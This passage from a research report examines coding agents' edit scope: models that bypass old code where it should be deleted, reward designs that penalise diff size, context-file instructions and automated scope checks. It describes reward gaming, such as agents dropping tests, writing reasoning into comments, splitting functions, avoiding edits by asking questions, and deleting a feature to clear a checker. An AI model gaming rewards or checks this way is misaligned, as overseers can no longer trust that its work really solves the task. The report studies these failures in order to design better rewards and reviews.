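Teaching a model to preserve code could worsen its tendency to keep code that should be removed. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, examined SWE-bench Verified patches from five models released in 2025 and found that the models often kept code that the developer's fix removed. In 29.0% of the patches that passed, the model left the old code in place and added a condition to bypass it. A reader then has to understand both paths and work out whether the old one still matters.

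The researchers added a check to 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. The check fails if the code that the developer deleted is still there. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts but passed both the tests and the new check in only 41.9%. Some of the patches that failed the check may be acceptable alternatives, since the check assumes the developer was right to delete the code.

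The researchers then built a benchmark of 200 real edits that only delete code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 79% right. Telling the models exactly which lines to delete helped all five that were tested this way, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added something.

A size penalty can make this worse by favoring a patch that skips old code over one that deletes it. Suppose a fix should delete 30 tokens from a 100-token function. The correct deletion has an edit distance of 0.30, the same as the minimal repair. Its excess is therefore 0, and under Zhu and colleagues' formula it receives a reward of 0.10. If a model instead adds a five-token condition to skip the old code, the edit distance is 5/105, or about 0.05. The excess is then −0.25, and if the tests pass, the reward is 0.35, more than three times the reward for the better patch.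 Treating negative excess as zero would remove this bonus, but the two patches would then receive the same reward.

This didn't matter much for the tiny planted faults, but it could in real projects. Patches that kept the old code behind a condition were larger than the developer's in 61.1% of cases, and a size penalty would discourage those. Claude Opus 4.5's were larger in only 33.0% of cases. In the other two thirds, a size-based reward would score the patch the same as the developer's or higher.

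Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried training a 7-billion-parameter model to delete code by adding 12,821 deletion examples to its training data, about 0.7% of the text. On the deletion benchmark, correct deletions rose from 6.5% to 13.7% of attempts, and attempts that left some of the unwanted code behind fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. However, attempts that deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. The trial was small and used only one model, but it suggests that models need examples of where a deletion should stop as well as examples of deleting.

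### What the training signals are made of

None of these methods learns from a reviewer's opinion of a change.

| Training | Source of the tasks | Guide to the right edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Faults from a fixed list | Reversal of the planted fault |
| Ke and colleagues | Faults the model planted itself | The model's other attempts |
| Zhong and colleagues | Merged pull requests, with functions rewritten by a model | Size of the developer's edit |
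| Yang and colleagues | Faulty and corrected solutions to programming problems | The corrected solution |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Deletions from real commits | The developer's deletion |

Two of these projects had people judge patches, but used the judgments only to check their measurements, not for training. Yang and colleagues, for example, asked three people with doctorates in computer science to choose the more reasonable of two patches for each of 50 bugs. The number of changed characters predicted their choices better than the number of changed lines did.

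The wider field also relies mainly on tests and reference solutions. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for code generation on running the code, and describes similarity to a reference solution as a supplement. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge agents' work, using test results as the only guide for more than nine tenths of the training data.

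AI companies say less about their methods, but some have described rewards that go beyond tests. Cursor reports that the reward for its Composer 2 model depends on correctness, succinctness and sound engineering. It also rewards good coding style and tests whether the model refrains from editing code when a user has only asked a question. It doesn't describe any labels from reviewers about scope. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created some training tasks by removing features from working programs and having the model restore them, with tests as the reward.

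Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns these responses into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. Compared with the previous version, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. A user who deletes an unrelated edit or complains about it is giving feedback on scope, but the company doesn't separate this from other reasons for dissatisfaction.

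Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, come closest to a reward based on review. They trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, on 150,290 pieces of work that users requested from the OpenHands agent. The critic learned to predict whether the pull request was merged and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. Only about 5% of the pieces had a label for merging and 3% had one for code survival. To make use of the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model check each piece for 24 signs of trouble, including scope creep.

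The critic was more accurate when trained on surviving code than on merges, which fits the evidence that merge decisions depend heavily on matters outside the code. The researchers also used its scores to choose examples for further training. However, the judgement about scope came from o3, and the human labels combined every kind of success and failure. Survival is also a weak guide to scope. An unrelated edit lowers the survival score if a reviewer has it removed, but counts as a success if nobody notices it. The measure includes only added and modified lines, so deletions earn no credit.

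As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a coding agent on reviewers' judgements about scope.

### How to build a reward from reviewers' judgements

Data for such a reward already exists. A trainer could start with preference pairs like the one from the celestia-core timeout fix, and with the CodeRabbit suggestions that developers rejected as out of scope. Paying reviewers to choose between two working patches for the same issue, as Yang and colleagues did, would cost more but could cover small unnecessary edits that reviewers normally let pass.

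The trainer would train a second model on these cases to estimate *q*, the probability that a reviewer would ask the author to remove something. The model's input would need to include the task and the surrounding code as well as the diff, because the same ten lines can be necessary in one task and unrelated in another. Including the project's guidelines would also help, since the kernel's developers and Google's disagree about small clean-ups.

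PRepair offers a sensible way to combine this estimate with tests. A failing patch scores 0, and a passing patch scores 1 − 0.05*q*, where *q* is the estimate. If the estimate is 0.9 for the timeout fix with its defensive code and 0.1 for the longer timeout alone, the two versions score 0.955 and 0.995. The narrower version scores higher, and any passing patch still scores higher than a failing one. A learning algorithm that doesn't magnify small differences would need a larger penalty.

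A few thousand judgements might be enough to begin with, since CROCODIL used only 355 tasks. But CROCODIL scores size with a fixed formula, whereas a model that estimates *q* has to learn from examples what reviewers object to, so the trainer should test the model on projects that were not in its training data. The model would also need fresh judgements as training continues, because the coding agent will start to produce patches unlike any the reviewers have assessed.

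### How such a reward could fail

An agent could learn to treat symptoms instead of causes, as in the two-line patch that skips a calculation when a value is missing. A reviewer may not object to the scope of such a small diff, so *q* would be low. The patches that bypass unwanted code instead of removing it show that models already do this without encouragement. Extra tests can catch some of these cases, for example by checking that the value is present or that the old code is gone. Reviewers could also judge separately whether the patch fixes the cause, so that a low *q* alone doesn't earn the full reward.

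Agents can also shrink a diff by leaving out tests. A limit on total lines encourages this, and so would an estimate of *q* that mostly reflected the length of the diff. The trainer could leave test files out of the size calculation and require, as the Rails maintainers do, a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

A size penalty also does not discourage additions that its measure ignores, such as comments under excess edit distance. Cursor's researchers saw a model start writing long reasoning in code comments during training, and they add new rewards when they notice such behaviour. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. A limit on lines could encourage an agent to cram several statements into one line, which makes a diff shorter but harder to read.

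An agent can also avoid the penalty by not editing at all. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which asking became a worse choice than editing, and the model's editing rate fell until the company changed the formula. A reward for staying in scope would create the same incentive, since an empty diff contains no unrelated edits. It would help to score an empty diff as a failure whenever the task requires a change, and to penalize questions whose answers are already in the issue.

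The hardest failure to detect may be a change that is too small for its task, such as one that adds a parameter to a method but misses some of its callers. In Rust or Java, the compiler will usually find the missed callers. In Python, a missed call fails only when it runs, so if no test reaches it, the incomplete patch looks correct and suitably small. CROCODIL's model neglected a rename inside a single function, in a language whose compiler checks for such errors. The training tasks should therefore include renames and interface changes that touch dozens of files, with tests for the distant callers, so that the agent sometimes needs a large diff to get the best score.

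## Instructions and automatic checks that limit a change

Most teams that use a coding agent can't retrain its model, but they can ask for a small change, write standing instructions, and check the diff automatically before a person reviews it. The best evidence is for asking for a small change, although it comes from short functions rather than whole projects. Two experiments with automatic checks had encouraging results, but neither covered working fixes that come with extra edits, a common problem for reviewers.

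### Asking the agent to keep existing code

Zhu and colleagues lowered the average excess edit distance in their benchmark from 0.195 to 0.131 by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. In a 100-token function with a one-token fault, that is like going from about 25 unneeded tokens to about 15.

The share of functions repaired also rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 model settings, and the success rate rose in 40 of them. The models that had over-edited the most also improved the most. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.30 to 0.16, while Claude Opus 4.7, which was already close to the minimal repair, hardly changed. The gains remained when the researchers reworded the clause, and smaller open-weight models improved too. The researchers suggest that the clause leads a model to treat the existing code as something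 to preserve rather than improve.

The clause can work badly for tasks that require deleting code. Models already tend to bypass old code instead of deleting it, and asking them to keep as much as possible could encourage this. For these tasks, the request should name the code to remove. It is also unclear how well the clause works on a whole project, where the agent has to choose which files to edit.

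### Standing instructions in context files

A team can put the same request in a context file so that nobody has to repeat it. In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder of 26.3% of them. The median set of instructions was 818 words. The rules most often covered coding conventions, how to build the program and how the agent should work. About 78% of the sets prohibited something, and about half required the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished.

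*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help four agents complete real Python tasks. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could be chance (p = 0.21), and increased costs by up to 19%. Files written by language models slightly lowered the success rate and increased costs by 20% or more. The newest model in the experiment was GPT-5.2.

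*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The experiment used only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Neither experiment measured unneeded code, so a context file could make diffs smaller without changing the success rate, if agents follow it. Agents do follow some instructions. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, they used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, Claude Code ran the full test suite about 2.4 times per attempt when warned that it took more than 20 minutes, and 3.7 times without the warning. But staying in scope is harder than using a named tool, because it requires a judgement about every edit. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents wrote more files when they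 had context files.

*Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) compared the size and merge rate of 15,549 agent pull requests from 148 projects before and after each project added instruction files. The merge rate rose by at least a fifth in 27.7% of the projects and fell by at least a fifth in 26.35%.

In the 99 projects with enough merged pull requests to compare, the number of changed lines rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in seven. About five of 99 comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, so these results are little evidence that instruction files generally make changes smaller. Files that contain a rule about scope may still do so, but this comparison didn't isolate them. The researchers also treated larger changes as a sign that agents were taking on more complex work, which may be true in some projects.

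There is slight evidence that scope rules help. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code". However, Zarzycki, apparently citing the same study, says that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones, so the benefit may have had little to do with the rules' content.

Agents may also follow instructions less reliably as they work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by McMillan with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. McMillan treats this finding as exploratory. If it also applies to instructions that limit scope, a rule given at the start of a long session may need repeating before the session ends.

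*ContextCov* (2026) presents a system that turns written rules into automatic checks. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks and 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt. The gain may not carry over to rules about the scope of a change, which are harder to check automatically.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that guidelines alone produced worse results than no guidelines in several categories of misbehaviour. The researchers attribute this to the guidelines calling for careful, precise edits while the agent still had only general-purpose tools. They recommend combining guidelines with tools that make narrower edits.

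### What AI companies ask of their agents

AI companies have published their own rules on extra work. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix, since the user probably wants the whole program to work, but not necessarily to fix them. OpenAI tells Codex, in instructions published with the agent's source code, to keep changes minimal and focused on the task, and to mention unrelated bugs instead of fixing them.

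These rules state what the companies want and don't show how often the agents comply. A project can add stricter rules. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, Codex combines the AGENTS.md files from the project's main folder down to the folder it is working in. A team could therefore add a file to the folder for a sensitive part of the program to narrow the scope of changes there.

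### Removing refactoring after the agent has finished

Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle, a tool that revises an agent's patch if it contains unneeded or faulty refactoring. It works on Java code in three steps:

1. A program called RefactoringMiner lists each refactoring in the patch, with its type and location.
2. A language model reads the issue, the code and the patch. It judges whether each refactoring is needed for the task and whether it is safe, meaning that it doesn't break other code.
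3. The model rewrites the patch according to those judgements.

The researchers tried two models as the judge, with these results:

| Judgement | Action | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and safe | Keep | 32.2% | 35.3% |
| Needed but unsafe | Repair | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| Not needed | Remove | 46.0% | 58.2% |

In one task, Gson, a Java library for reading and writing JSON, ignored a setting called `nullSafe` in some cases. An agent using GPT-4o wrote the correct logic for a fix, but it also replaced the top of the file with code from an unrelated test, so the program no longer compiled. RefactoringMiner reported the pasted code as a moved class, and the judge marked it for removal. The judge also marked a new `nullSafe` parameter as needed but unsafe because of the damaged code around it. The model restored the top of the file and kept the parameter, and the revised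 patch passed all the tests.

Averaged over the two judges, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% of previously unresolved patches passed all their tests. Gemini raised the share that compiled from 18.9% to 47.0% and solved 16 of 370 unresolved cases, while DeepSeek raised it from 19.8% to 29.6% and solved 6 of 476. With each judge, six patches that had compiled before no longer did.

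The starting rates are low partly because the researchers left out patches that already resolved their issue. This was reasonable for a test of repair, but it excluded working patches with unneeded refactoring, so the results don't show whether RefUntangle can trim such patches without breaking them. Some of the improvement may also have come just from giving a model a second look at a broken patch, as the Gson case suggests.

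The judgements are uncertain because the researchers didn't have people check them on a large scale. DeepSeek flagged something to remove or repair in 71% of the patches it assessed, and Gemini in 50%. RefUntangle would also miss much of the excess in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, because new input checks and extra features aren't refactoring.

The patches came from agents using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer agents probably produce fewer patches that fail to compile, which would leave RefUntangle less to repair, but newer models might also be better at identifying what a task needs.

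### Asking agents to review correct code

A check can also help by showing that no edit is needed. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested this in November 2026 with five pull requests that each added a small, correct feature to an open-source project. Claude Code reviewed each pull request five times with each of three models, for 25 runs per model. It was told to check the change against the project's conventions, fix any problems and keep its edits minimal.

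| Model, working alone | Left the code alone | Made needless edits | Deleted the feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 21.6 |

The agents made needless edits in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. In five runs, Fable, the largest model, avoided needless edits only by deleting the new feature. Wynter suggests that the agents took the instruction to fix any problems as a sign that problems existed.

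In another 75 runs, Wynter told the agents to fix whatever CodeAssure, a commercial checker, had reported. CodeAssure had reported nothing, and the agents made no code edits. Wynter acknowledges that this comparison can't show how much the checker helped, because the instructions were different. An agent asked to work through an empty list has an obvious reason to stop. Wynter is also affiliated with the company that develops CodeAssure, and the agents repeatedly reviewed the same five pull requests.

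The results for the agents working alone show that asking for minimal edits doesn't necessarily stop an agent from editing code that needs no changes. Haiku and Sonnet each still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs when GitHub Copilot reviewed the same pull requests and passed on its comments.

Free code analysis tools may give a team the same signal to stop as a commercial checker. Wynter also ran nine free tools, and none reported a problem in the lines that the five correct pull requests changed. But together they found only 8 of 31 defects that Wynter had planted in 25 other pull requests, so a clean report from them is weak evidence that the code is correct.

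Those 25 pull requests also show how a check can encourage the wrong kind of small change. Many of the defects were in newly added files, so an agent could remove the defect by deleting the file. Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. It did so in 17 runs when it had CodeAssure's findings but no warning about deleted files, and in none when it also had the warning. But the warning covered only files that the agent had deleted or emptied, and in some Python repairs the agents kept the file and removed the new behaviour from it.

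An incomplete check can also lead an agent to leave a fix unfinished. In one pull request, four calls to a function needed a new argument, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had repaired the whole defect in every run without CodeAssure.

### A procedure for a team

A team could combine these measures in four steps:

1. **State the scope.** Name the behaviour to change and the tests or documentation that should come with it. Ask the agent to keep as much of the original code as possible.
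2. **Separate other discoveries.** Ask the agent to list unrelated problems without fixing them.
3. **Compare the diff with the request.** For each edit, identify the part of the request that requires it.
4. **Split or return the excess.** Move useful but unrelated fixes to their own pull requests, and have the agent remove edits that nobody needs. Then run the tests again.

For the program that reads dates and gets the month wrong, the request could be: "Correct the month and add a test for it. Keep as much of the original code as possible. List other problems without fixing them." The agent might ignore part of this request and return five edits.

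| Edit | Decision |
|---|---|
| Corrects the month | Keep |
| Adds a test that fails on the old code | Keep, because the request includes it |
| Stops the crash on empty files | Move to its own pull request, with a test |
| Corrects the spelling of `recieved` | Remove, unless the project allows small clean-ups |
| Checks the type of the file name | Remove, because the fix works without it |

If the duplicated helper function also gets the month wrong, the team should widen the stated scope to include both copies.

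Only the request to keep existing code has been tested directly for its effect on unneeded edits. Spelling out the rest of the scope is sensible, and has some indirect support from Qu and colleagues' experiment on actions such as deleting files. Listing other discoveries separately is also sensible and agrees with the companies' rules and many projects' guidelines, but no experiment shows how well it works.

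The evidence partly supports comparing the diff with the request. RefUntangle made this comparison for refactoring in failed Java patches, and Goel and colleagues' block test can find other edits for a person to check. If an agent does the comparison, Wynter's results suggest asking it to list unneeded edits, and telling it that the list may be empty, instead of asking it to fix any problems it finds.

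The evidence for the last step is weaker, mainly the JPacman experiment, in which splitting a change didn't help reviewers find more bugs, and Lamb's hand-picked successes at DataFusion. A team could test the whole procedure by using it for a random half of its agent's tasks, then comparing how often reviewers ask for edits to be removed and how often fixes turn out to be incomplete between the two halves.
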